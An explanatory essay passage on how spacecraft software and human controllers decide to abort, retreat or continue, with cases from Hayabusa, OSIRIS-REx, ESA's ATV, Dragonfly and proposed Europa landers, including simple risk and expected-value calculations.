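The choice of site also affected the likelihood of an abort. A site called Nightingale had more fine material to collect, but the team estimated that an attempt there had just under an 8% chance of ending in an abort. At the other finalist, Osprey, the chance was about a tenth of that. Most members of the mission's advisory board preferred Nightingale because a first attempt that reached the surface there was more likely to collect enough material. A minority doubted the predictions about the surface and thought almost any contact would collect enough. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale, and NASA headquarters agreed.

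An abort would have been safe for the spacecraft, but the team could have lost its preferred site, Nightingale. Getzandanner and colleagues point out that thruster exhaust could have disturbed the ground there and forced a move to Osprey. The spacecraft carried enough gas for three sampling attempts, but NASA did not expect to be ready for one at Osprey before January 2021.

After a successful first rehearsal in April 2020, some of the team wanted to skip the second and go straight to sampling in August. They argued that the second rehearsal would take the spacecraft most of the way down anyway, and that the software could abort the sampling attempt if necessary. Others wanted more data first, because an abort at 5 metres might spoil the site. The project's leaders kept the rehearsal and postponed the sampling to October.

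During the real descent, the software calculated a 0% chance of unsafe contact, and the spacecraft touched down within a metre of its target. The flight is therefore good evidence that the navigation works, but the hazard map never had to stop an attempt. The team had, however, tested the retreat in the April rehearsal, which ended with the same kind of back-away burn.

### How a second rule blocked Hayabusa's abort

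Japan's first asteroid probe, Hayabusa, reached the asteroid Itokawa in 2005. During a practice descent on 4 November, at a height of about 700 metres, its navigation computer detected anomalous data. According to a JAXA statement published by SpaceDaily, ground controllers then sent the abort command. The signal took around 17 minutes to arrive, and Hayabusa descended a few hundred metres further before it turned back. It had room for this at that height, but near the surface the decision to abort had to be made on board.

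The first landing attempt followed on 20 November. The times below come mainly from JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005).

| Japanese time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:33 | Controllers order the final vertical descent |
| 5:40 | At 17 metres, Hayabusa begins to align itself with the slope below and stops sending telemetry, as planned |
| Soon afterwards | An obstacle sensor detects reflected light, and the software calls for an abort |
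| About 6:10 | Hayabusa touches the surface and bounces |
| About 6:40 | It settles on the surface |
| 6:58 | Controllers order an emergency take-off |

After Hayabusa's software called for an abort, a second safety rule prevented the spacecraft from climbing away. The rule allowed it to fire its thrusters to ascend only if its tilt was within a set margin, and at that moment the tilt was too large. Ascending while tilted would have moved the spacecraft partly sideways, close to the ground, so the software continued the descent as the safer option.

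Hayabusa had a condition for aborting, a decision maker and enough time to act, but it could not reach the safer state. It also missed its sample, because the software had not activated the touchdown sensor and the spacecraft therefore did not fire the bullet meant to knock material loose from the surface.

The controllers did not know that Hayabusa had landed. They were receiving only a plain radio signal, which let them measure the probe's speed. Matogawa (2005), in *Hayabusa*, recalls that the probe seemed to be drifting about 10 metres up, and that the team waited half an hour without knowing what was happening. Project manager Junichiro Kawaguchi then ordered it to ascend because heat from the surface could damage its equipment. The order was right even though the team was wrong about where the probe was. Kawaguchi also ordered the probe into safe mode before a change of ground station,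 so that the team would not lose it during the switch.

Hayabusa had suffered no serious damage, but it took the team two days to restore normal control. They tried again on 26 November with fewer abort conditions. Matogawa's *The Longest Day of "HAYABUSA"* (2005) lists the three that remained:

- The laser altimeter lost sight of the asteroid.
- Two of the four beams of the short-range distance sensor failed.
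- The probe was tilted by more than 60° relative to the surface.

Hayabusa's team switched off the abort triggered by the obstacle sensor, which had also interrupted a rehearsal even at its lowest sensitivity. The sensor detected something again during the descent, but the spacecraft carried on and touched the surface.

The team had good reason to distrust the sensor, and the probe survived. The last detection may still have been correct, because Hayabusa could have come down beside a real obstacle. Matogawa also reported that two sampling bullets had fired, but JAXA could not later confirm this. The capsule nevertheless brought more than a thousand tiny grains of Itokawa back to Earth in 2010. If the team had kept every abort condition, the attempt might have ended without contact.

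### Hayabusa2 and Tianwen-2

Hayabusa2's software could call off a descent much earlier. In September 2018 it stopped a rehearsal at about 600 metres because the laser altimeter could no longer measure the distance to Ryugu. JAXA's *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1 (TD1-R1)* suggests that the dark surface reflected too little light. In May 2019 the software stopped another descent at about 50 metres because the altimeter returned a wrong distance, as JAXA's *The Pinpoint Touchdown* explains.

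Both aborts were reasonable, although neither was a response to a physical danger near the asteroid. A probe that does not know its height should not keep descending, and Hayabusa2 had somewhere safe to go. The second abort kept it from dropping a marker it needed for a later landing. But the team had programmed the camera to take pictures even during an emergency ascent, so it still photographed the area near an artificial crater. JAXA said in its *Hayabusa2 reporter briefing* (2019) that it expected no delay to later plans. The team then scheduled a second operation with almost the same plan.

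China's Tianwen-2 probe collected its first sample on 5 December 2026. Its target, the asteroid 2016 HO3 (Kamoʻoalewa), is about 20 metres across, the smallest body any mission has sampled. *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the probe used autonomous navigation 30 metres above the asteroid to match its rotation and line up with the sampling site. The probe then descended vertically, collected material with brushes and a jet of gas, and lifted off. Onboard video confirmed that it had a sample.

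The asteroid turns once every 28 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's "mini moon"*. A probe at a height of 30 metres would have to circle at about 15 centimetres a second to stay above one spot on the equator. But the spin makes it easier to leave. If the asteroid is as dense as ordinary rock, the outward effect of its rotation at the equator is about 20 times its gravity, so a probe that lost thrust there would tend to drift off instead of settling on the surface as Hayabusa did on Itokawa.

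Before the sampling, the Chinese team sent Tianwen-2 down to several heights to test its control and the sampling strategy. China's space agency has announced how the probe approached the asteroid but not what would have made it turn back. The first sampling is therefore better evidence that the probe can navigate accurately than that it can abort reliably. The agency plans more attempts before the probe leaves in April 2027, if they do not endanger it.

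### The ATV's independent way out

The European Space Agency's (ESA) Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) carried cargo to the International Space Station and docked without a pilot. It weighed more than 20 tonnes, and a collision could have killed the station's crew. ESA therefore needed a stronger safeguard than most asteroid missions, which risk only the spacecraft.

ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes two separate control systems. Three identical main computers flew the approach and checked one another, while the Monitoring and Safing Unit compared the ATV's position and the computers' performance with stored data. The ATV had to stay within a safety corridor on its way to the docking port. If the ATV endangered the station or the main computers failed, the unit would disconnect those computers, move the ATV away and point it at the Sun to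 maintain power.

The unit had its own computers, software, batteries, thrusters and sensors for tracking the ATV's path. DART's collision avoidance had lacked this independence. The unit only had to recognise an unacceptable approach and leave, which was much simpler than the main computers' job of working out how to dock. Its software needed 15,000 lines of code, compared with about a million for the whole vehicle. ESA kept the software small so that engineers could test it thoroughly, and a second company tested it independently, partly by trying to make it fail.

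The ATV approached in stages and stopped at hold points, including ones 3.5 kilometres, 19 metres and 11 metres from the station. The stops gave people time to check the vehicle before it moved closer. If something was wrong, they could choose a response to suit the problem:

- A Retreat took the ATV back to an earlier hold point.
- An Escape took it to a safe distance, from which it could later return.
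- A Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre put the independent unit in control and pushed the ATV away at about 5 metres a second.

The crew or the control centre in Toulouse could order an Escape, according to ESA's *Jules Verne ATV Demonstration Day 1 sequence of events*. The crew could start the Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre with a red button on a panel inside the station, and the independent unit could also start it automatically.

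An escape manoeuvre has to change the spacecraft's orbit so that the spacecraft keeps drifting away from the station. A spacecraft that only moves straight up or down from the station's orbit comes back to its starting point about 90 minutes later.

ESA demonstrated these manoeuvres with the first ATV, *Jules Verne*, before allowing it to dock.

| Date in 2008 | Demonstration | Who gave the order |
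|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre, more than 16,000 kilometres from the station | Control centre |
| 29 March | Approach from 39 to 3.5 kilometres, then Escape | Control centre |
| 31 March | Approach to 11 metres, Retreat to 19 metres, then Escape | Crew |

The ATV *Jules Verne* was far from the ISS during the first test, so it practised avoiding an imaginary point in space. *European space freighter checks avoidance feature* (Clark, 2008) reports that controllers sent the avoidance command at 07:57 GMT and returned the ATV to its normal computers at 09:35. On later dates the ATV practised approaching the station. *Jules Verne ATV approaches the ISS* (ESA, 2008) notes that NASA and Russian partners analysed the results of the first practice day before the second could begin. The ATV docked on 3 April.

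The tests showed that the ATV would carry out an order to retreat and could get away. They did not show that its monitoring unit would detect a dangerous approach by itself, because people ordered every retreat. Successful dockings add little evidence on that point, because the unit only monitors when an approach goes well. After the March test, project manager John Ellwood told reporters that the ATV could approach the station in complete safety because it always had an independent way to leave, which was a broader conclusion than the tests supported.

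### Who may stop and who may continue

The ATV's designers let any one of the unit, the crew and the ground stop an approach, but an approach needed a review before it went ahead. This was sensible because a mistaken order to retreat would usually use some fuel and delay the docking by a few days, while a mistaken order to continue could destroy the vehicle and endanger the crew.

Suppose each of three watchers misses one dangerous approach in ten and needlessly stops one safe approach in 50, and their mistakes are independent. If any of them can order a retreat, all three will miss only one dangerous approach in 1,000, but they will call off almost 6% of the safe ones. The extra retreats are worthwhile if the spacecraft can easily try again.

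Whether it can is part of a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that continuing will destroy the spacecraft and *r* the chance that retreating will. Let *c* be the cost of giving up the attempt, as a fraction of the cost of losing the spacecraft. Stopping is then the better choice if

*p* > *r* + *c*

The following values are invented.

| Situation | Risk of retreat (*r*) | Cost of giving up (*c*) | Stop if the risk of continuing exceeds |
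|---|---|---|---|
| Docking with plenty of fuel | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Docking with a faulty thruster | 5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Last possible sampling attempt | 0.1% | 40% | 40.1% |
| Landing with too little fuel to climb | 100% | Any | Never |

When a mission can try again, almost any sign of danger justifies a retreat, so letting several people and programs order one does little harm. A 0.5% limit like the one on OSIRIS-REx's map makes sense if losing an attempt is about a two-hundredth as bad as losing the spacecraft. The team did not have to assign a value to either loss, but its limit suited a mission that could make another attempt.

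On the last attempt, unlike earlier ones, a needless stop ends the chance of a sample. Hayabusa's team was close to this position in November 2005, when the probe had lost two of its reaction wheels and had already made several descents without a confirmed sample. Stopping a descent because of an oversensitive obstacle sensor therefore risked more than it had before. This did not justify removing every safeguard, and the team kept those that dealt with lost distance readings and a dangerous tilt.

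A retreat that is easy early in an approach can become dangerous later if fuel runs low. The ATV's two control systems were separate except that they shared propellant. If a fault in the main system had used up the propellant before the independent unit stepped in, the unit could not have moved the vehicle. An abort therefore needs a fuel limit that triggers the retreat early enough and a rule that reserves the last of the fuel for it.

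Doing nothing can be dangerous even when a spacecraft is healthy and has enough fuel. OSIRIS-REx had to release its sample capsule on 24 September 2023, four hours before the capsule entered the Earth's atmosphere. Burns and Lauretta explain that keeping the capsule would have put the spacecraft in an orbit much closer to the Sun than its designers had intended, delaying the return and possibly ending the mission.

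Keeping the capsule would have endangered the spacecraft, so the team set the conditions for release in advance. Controllers would go ahead if the spacecraft was able to release the capsule and the predicted landing point lay within an agreed part of a military range in Utah. Both conditions were met when the team made the decision at about two in the morning. If the predicted landing point had been outside the agreed area, the team would have had reason to keep the capsule anyway, because it could have landed on people.

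## What Dragonfly and ocean-world landers will be allowed to decide

NASA plans to launch Dragonfly in July 2028 and land it on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 2034. The lander, about the size of a small car, will use eight rotors to fly from site to site and study the kind of chemistry that may have preceded life on Earth. Titan suits a rotorcraft because its air is over four times as dense as Earth's and its gravity is a seventh as strong. In *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan*, Wright, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect a flight every 16 to 32 Earth days for more than three years.

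A signal takes up to 90 minutes to travel between Saturn and Earth, according to Aerospace America. Most of Dragonfly's flights will take less time than that, so its software has to make every in-flight decision. On the ground, Dragonfly can wait for instructions, so people on Earth can choose its landing sites and samples. Proposed landers for the icy moons Europa and Enceladus would have far less time to wait, so their software would also need authority over some scientific choices.

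### What people decide between flights

Dragonfly flies on a battery because its generator, which turns heat from plutonium into electricity, supplies far too little power for flight. The paper *Dragonfly* (Lorenz, Turtle and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design in which flying took a little over 2,000 watts and the generator produced about 70. At those rates, the generator needs more than a day to replace the energy used in one hour of flight.

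The lander has plenty of time to recharge. A day on Titan lasts 16 Earth days, and Earth is above the horizon for about eight of them. Even with the longest signal delay, 64 exchanges would fit in that time. The real number will be lower, but *Dragonfly Reliability* (Smith, 2022) still describes the schedule as relaxed.

According to *Dragonfly* (Hibbard, Adams and colleagues, 2017), the ground team uploads a flight profile each Titan day, along with settings that define a safe landing zone. After landing, Dragonfly raises its main antenna and sends back flight data and pictures. Within a few hours, one of its instruments can identify the main chemical elements in the ground. Scientists on Earth then decide whether to drill. They can keep the lander at an interesting site for as long as they like, or have it hop a few metres to reach different material.

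| Matter | People on Earth | Software in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Choose the destination and the time of take-off | Continue, turn back or land early if something goes wrong |
| Landing spot | Approve a site after studying scans of it | Find the way to it, or choose a spot on the first flight |
| Hazards | Set the limits for rocks and slopes | Measure the ground and rank the safe areas |
| Science | Decide whether to drill and how long to stay | Take pictures and measurements that scientists have requested |

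CASPER could rearrange a week of activities on Earth Observing-1, whereas Dragonfly's flight software mostly chooses between responses that engineers have prepared. Dragonfly's authority is therefore closer to E3 than to E4 on the European scale of autonomy. The consequences of a bad choice are much greater, however, because a mistake in the air can destroy the lander within seconds.

### Scouting a site before landing there

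Pictures from orbit do not show every rock on Titan that could tip a lander over. Lorenz and colleagues therefore propose a "leapfrog" scheme, in which Dragonfly flies over a possible site, lands somewhere already known to be safe, and sends its measurements to Earth. It lands at the new site on a later flight, and only if people have approved the site.

Suppose Dragonfly is allowed to fly at most 12 kilometres on one charge, well below what it could manage. It starts at site A. Sites B, C and D lie in a straight line, 4, 8 and 12 kilometres away.

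| Flight | Route | Distance flown | Lands at | Site the ground can now study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out to B and back | 8 km | A | B |
| 2 | Out to C, then back to B | 12 km | B | C |
| 3 | From B out to D, then back to C | 12 km | C | D |

If the scans of zone B show no safe spot, the team picks another zone and repeats the first flight, so the lander never has to come down on ground that nobody has examined.

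Under this scheme, from the second flight on, Dragonfly flies 12 kilometres to advance by 4, a third of the distance it could cover by flying straight to new sites. Lorenz and colleagues accept the slower progress because the scheme would let the mission attempt rougher and more interesting terrain, such as places where liquid water may once have mixed with organic material. Between dunes, the extra caution may be unnecessary. In elevation data for the Namib desert, whose dunes resemble Titan's, 95% of the area slopes by less than 6°, and they assume a lander that can tolerate about 10°. However, the data has only one height for every 30 metres, which is too coarse to show boulders.

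Scouting lets engineers on Earth, rather than the lander, choose the landing site, and gives them time to find errors. If a fault in the lidar (a laser instrument that measures distances) made rough ground look smooth, engineers could compare its scans with the pictures before Dragonfly relied on the scans. They could not do this if Dragonfly scanned a site and landed there on the same flight.

The mission can also widen the software's authority in steps, as the Perseverance team did with its planner. Lorenz and colleagues suggest starting with a hop of a few seconds over ground already visible in pictures, then making longer flights that return to the same spot. Early hops could rely on motion sensors alone. Dragonfly would start navigating by camera once the team had confirmed that its pictures were good enough and that Titan's surface had enough landmarks.

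### What the software decides in the air

Dragonfly's gyroscopes and accelerometers measure its turns and changes in speed. Its pressure sensors and lidar measure its height, and software compares successive camera images to calculate its speed over the ground.

Small errors in estimated speed add up to large errors in estimated position. If the software overestimated the lander's speed by 1%, its position estimate would be off by 40 metres after 4 kilometres, and a safe landing area may be only 10 metres in radius. The lander therefore saves pictures along the way, which its engineers call breadcrumbs. When it passes the same place again, it matches its current view to a saved picture and corrects its position estimate. It can also use breadcrumbs from earlier flights, so scouting a site makes it easier to find again.

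Picture matching can go wrong if the software picks a feature that moves. The team tested the method by flying a half-scale model over the Imperial Dunes in California. Lorenz told Aerospace America that it worked well but could mistake the model's own shadow for a fixed landmark. He does not expect this problem on Titan, because haze there scatters the sunlight. The test still shows how the software could arrive at a wrong state estimate with every sensor working.

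NASA and Johns Hopkins APL, which is building Dragonfly, have written decision trees for problems in flight. According to Aerospace America, these help the flight computer decide whether to land at once, hop to a nearby spot, scout the next site or go back to the last one. For example, Michael Marshall, a guidance engineer on the project, told the magazine that the lander continues if a problem occurs when it is at least halfway to its approved landing site. If the problem occurs earlier, the lander can return to where it took off.

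On a direct flight, the halfway rule sends Dragonfly to whichever safe site is closer, regardless of the wind. Lorenz and colleagues give a cruising speed of about 10 metres a second and predicted winds of up to 2 metres a second. On a 12-kilometre flight into the strongest of those winds, the lander would cover the ground at 8 metres a second going forward and 12 going back, so returning would be quicker until it had flown 7.2 kilometres. Under the halfway rule, it would continue to its destination once it had flown 6 kilometres. This would add at most about four minutes of flying, and engineers can test such a simple rule more easily than one that depends on a wind estimate.

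Both choices are good because each ends at a place known to be safe. Landing immediately is riskier, but it may be the only option if the battery or several rotors fail. Losing one rotor should not force the lander down, since Dragonfly can fly with seven.

### The first flight

None of these protections will apply when Dragonfly arrives. It will have no take-off site to return to and no earlier scans of the ground, and it will begin its first flight by falling from a parachute.

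Controllers on Earth will not be able to help Dragonfly land. The lander should separate about 129 minutes after it enters the atmosphere, although the descent could take almost two and a half hours. A command sent in response to the first news of entry would arrive at least 134 minutes after entry, based on the shortest signal delay recorded during the Cassini mission to Saturn. The powered flight takes 20 to 40 minutes. By the time news of the separation reaches Earth, the lander will have been on the ground for almost half an hour or more, whether or not it landed safely.

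Wright and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. About 2.9 kilometres up, the lander drops roughly a metre on cables, so that its rotors hang clear of the backshell, the rear half of its protective shell.
2. The rotors turn at different speeds to stop the lander spinning.
3. At 906 metres above the ground, the software slows the rotors to idle, waits two seconds and fires the devices that release the lander.
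4. The lander falls for up to two and a half seconds until it is clear of the backshell.
5. It rolls to one side to escape the turbulent air around its own rotors, and reaches controlled flight within 18 to 24 seconds.
6. It descends to about 110 metres and flies north, scanning the ground with its lidar.
7. When it has found a safe spot, it turns round, flies back and lands there.

The third step has a deadline, because a late release leaves too little height to recover from the fall. In the version the team simulated in 2025, the software could delay the release from about 1,000 metres down to 800 metres if the lander was moving too unsteadily. At 800 metres it would release the lander anyway, because the designers had judged an unsteady release less dangerous than one at a lower height.

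During the fifth step, the software relies on gyroscopes and accelerometers alone. This is a reasonable risk for such a short time. A speed error of 0.6 metres a second, as large as DART's, would put the position off by only about 14 metres after 24 seconds, and the other sensors then resume and correct it.

Dragonfly's software will have its widest choice of the mission when it searches for a landing spot. It will build a relief map from lidar scans and look for areas at least 10 metres in radius with few or no rocks over 25 centimetres high and few or no slopes over 10°. It will then rank these areas by the chance of a safe touchdown. The lander also needs pictures of the chosen area to recognise it after turning round. People have already made the search easier by choosing a northward heading, which takes Dragonfly across the dunes, so it should soon reach one of the flat stretches between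 them.

From 20 metres down, the lander ignores its cameras and lidar because the rotors may raise dust. These last 20 metres take about 50 seconds at the planned speed of 0.4 metres a second. At 5 metres, the lander also stops using its pressure sensors, because air pushed back from the ground could distort their readings. At the same height, its software starts checking for touchdown and the lander is committed to landing. Mars Polar Lander's software had no such limit on when it could record a touchdown.

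The team will also switch off the safe-mode response for the whole descent, because a falling lander cannot stop and wait. Controllers will receive only simple radio tones, each lasting about a minute and marking an event. The lander may stop sending those to save energy for the flight. After touchdown, it will search for Earth with an antenna, and people will decide the next steps.

### Simulated flight and assembly

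NASA (2026) announced on 23 October that Dragonfly had completed its first simulated flight, in which the lander separated from its backshell, scanned the dunes, found a safe site, turned and landed. Nobody will be able to supervise these steps, so they are the right ones to simulate early. But a simulation can leave out what goes wrong in flight, as happened with Schiaparelli and ispace's first Moon lander.

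Titan's air is the largest uncertainty for the release. Engineers have twice changed the rotors to improve control, according to Aerospace America. In 2023 they went from two blades per rotor to three for more lift. The new rotors had to sit closer to the body to fit inside the shell, which created a suction effect that made it harder to keep the lander from turning. They then tilted the upper rotors away from the body, and wind-tunnel tests confirmed that this reduced the problem. Seokkwan Yoon of NASA told the magazine that the team was still running more detailed simulations to increase its confidence before the launch. The models are based largely on measurements from the Huygens probe's single descent to Titan in 2005.

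Assembly of Dragonfly is well under way. Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reported in March that the main electronics had passed their first power checks. In May and early June, technicians hung the lander's frame from bungee cords, with weights in place of the instruments, and measured how vibrations at the rotors travelled to key sensors on the body (Johns Hopkins APL, *NASA’s Dragonfly Clears Key Tests as Titan Rotorcraft Takes Shape*, 2026). These vibrations matter for the software as well as the structure, because shaking the sensors can spoil the software's estimate of the lander's position and motion. The fuselage was ready on 29 June, ahead of schedule.

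Johns Hopkins APL's *NASA's Titan-Bound Dragonfly Rotorcraft Gets Its Eyes* (2026) reported on 24 November that DragonCam, a set of seven cameras, was the first of the spacecraft's science instruments to arrive. Lockheed Martin will test the complete flight hardware in Colorado, and the spacecraft should return to Johns Hopkins APL in late 2027 for its final environmental tests. Dragonfly has passed tests of its structure and some of its electronics, but the evidence for its decision-making in flight still comes from simulations, wind tunnels and flights of smaller craft on Earth.

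### Why a lander on Europa could not wait

Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's small moon Enceladus both have oceans beneath their ice. Chien points to recent findings that make them attractive places to look for life, including carbon dioxide on Europa and phosphates from Enceladus. JPL has developed concepts for a Europa lander and an Enceladus robot called EELS (Exobiology Extant Life Surveyor), but neither has a launch date. According to Chien, the Europa work has already helped fund Perseverance's planner.

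A Europa lander of this kind would run on non-rechargeable batteries, so it would have a few weeks to do its work. Europa turns once every 85 hours, and at most landing sites Earth would be below the horizon for about half of that time. In a three-week mission, the lander would lose contact about six times, for about 42 hours each time. It would still drain its batteries during these gaps, because its computer and heaters have to stay on.

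Radiation is another reason for a Europa lander to do its most important work early, since it might not be able to do it later. Jupiter's magnetic field traps fast particles that strike Europa's surface, damage electronics and can corrupt a computer's memory. The radiation also breaks down organic molecules near the surface, so the lander would have to dig for better-preserved material. Enceladus has much milder radiation, but it is as far from Earth as Titan, and its vents are hard to reach and poorly mapped.

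Nobody has dug on either moon. Pictures from a passing spacecraft can help people choose a landing site, but they do not show how hard the ice is there. That would become clear only once the lander started to dig. If the ice proved too hard, the lander would have to decide whether to continue, try elsewhere or save its energy, possibly during a 42-hour gap in contact.

### Choosing by expected value

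Decision-theoretic planning is a method for choices of this kind, and Chien presents it as part of the Europa Lander work. The planner considers the possible outcomes of each plan, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected value = *p*₁ × *v*₁ + *p*₂ × *v*₂ + …

It then chooses the plan with the highest total. Perseverance's scheduler does not weigh probabilities in this way.

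In an invented example, a lander has 500 watt-hours left. It can use 200 to take and analyse an ordinary sample, which scientists have valued at 40 points. Its arm can also reach a better spot, where a sample would be worth 70 points, but the lander would have to use 250 watt-hours to clear the surface and then 200 on the sample. There is an 80% chance that the ice is soft enough. The lander does not have enough energy for both samples.

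| Plan | Ice is soft enough (80%) | Ice is too hard (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ordinary sample now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Dig at the better spot whatever happens | 70 | 0 | 56 |
| Try the better spot, but go back if the ice is too hard | 70 | 40 | 64 |

The third plan is the best, and it depends on onboard replanning. If the lander detects hard ice after using 150 watt-hours, it still has 350, enough for the ordinary sample. If it needed approval from Earth first and had just lost contact, it would have to wait 42 hours. At a standby power of 10 watts, the wait would take 420 watt-hours, more than the lander has left, so it could not collect any sample.

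The 80% is the weakest part of such a calculation, because it would be largely a guess. Digging regardless is better than taking the ordinary sample only if the chance of soft ice is above 57% (40 ÷ 70). A wrong guess matters much less under the third plan, which does no worse than the ordinary sample even when soft ice is unlikely, as long as the lander stops digging before it has used more than 300 watt-hours. A reliable way to recognise a failed attempt may therefore be more useful than an accurate forecast.

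People keep a good deal of control by setting the points. Suppose the mission's minimum goal is one analysed sample of any kind, so scientists add 100 points for the first sample analysed. The ordinary sample is now worth 140. Digging regardless falls behind it, at 136, because it carries a 20% risk of getting nothing. The flexible plan still leads with 164. Scientists would need to agree on these values before landing and test them on many imagined situations to see whether they approved of the resulting choices.

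### Trials on glaciers

JPL field-tested the Europa Lander work on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska in 2022, according to Chien. EELS underwent several tests on the Athabasca Glacier in Canada in 2022 and 2023. The Europa lander would stay where it landed and choose where to dig and what to analyse. EELS is a snake-like robot designed to cross the surface of Enceladus and climb down into the vents that release water from the moon's ocean. Its software would mainly have to decide how to move without getting stuck, in places where the ice could block radio contact.

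A trial on a glacier can expose assumptions that a simulator would share with the planner, because engineers do not choose how hard the ice is or where the cracks run. But the ice is far warmer and softer than Europa's, gravity is several times stronger, and there is no comparable radiation. Engineers can also walk over and repair a stuck arm. Such trials can show that software copes with unfamiliar ground, but they cannot provide the probabilities a planner would need on another world.

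### The sample that software might throw away

Scientists have good reason to worry about giving these choices to software. Designers build a detector to find what they expect, and signs of life on another world might not match those expectations. If the software rejected the one sample that mattered, scientists might never know. Earth Observing-1 could delete a cloudy picture of a volcano because it could take another on a later pass, but a lander with a dying battery would not get another chance.

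One reply is that a lander without this authority also loses samples. If it followed a fixed list, it might spend its energy on hard ice or poor material, and if it waited for advice, it might analyse fewer samples. In the example above, the expected value would fall from 64 to 56 or 40 if the software could not change its plan. This answers the general objection to onboard choice, but it does not help if the software's criteria for a good sample are wrong.

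A lander's decisions about physical samples are harder to reverse than its decisions about data. Digging uses energy that the lander cannot recover, and it may have to choose where to dig before Earth can answer. With data, the lander can store everything and send a short summary of each result, and scientists can then request the full results that look interesting. The software would decide only what to send first, and people could correct that choice at the next contact if the lander was still working.

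Sending a few results at random is unlikely to catch a decisive one that the lander's software ranked too low. If a lander has 100 results and can send 10 in full, and it sends the 8 ranked highest plus 2 picked at random from the other 92, a decisive result among those 92 has only about a 2% chance of being sent. Short summaries of all 100 would give it a much better chance of being noticed, though random picks are still useful for checking the ranking.

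Dragonfly largely avoids this dilemma. If its scientists are unsure about a sample, they can leave the lander where it is, study the first measurements and drill again at a different depth. A Europa lander could partly avoid it too, if it had enough energy to analyse an ordinary sample early and send the results to Earth. Its software could then take greater risks, because a bad choice would no longer leave the mission without any results.
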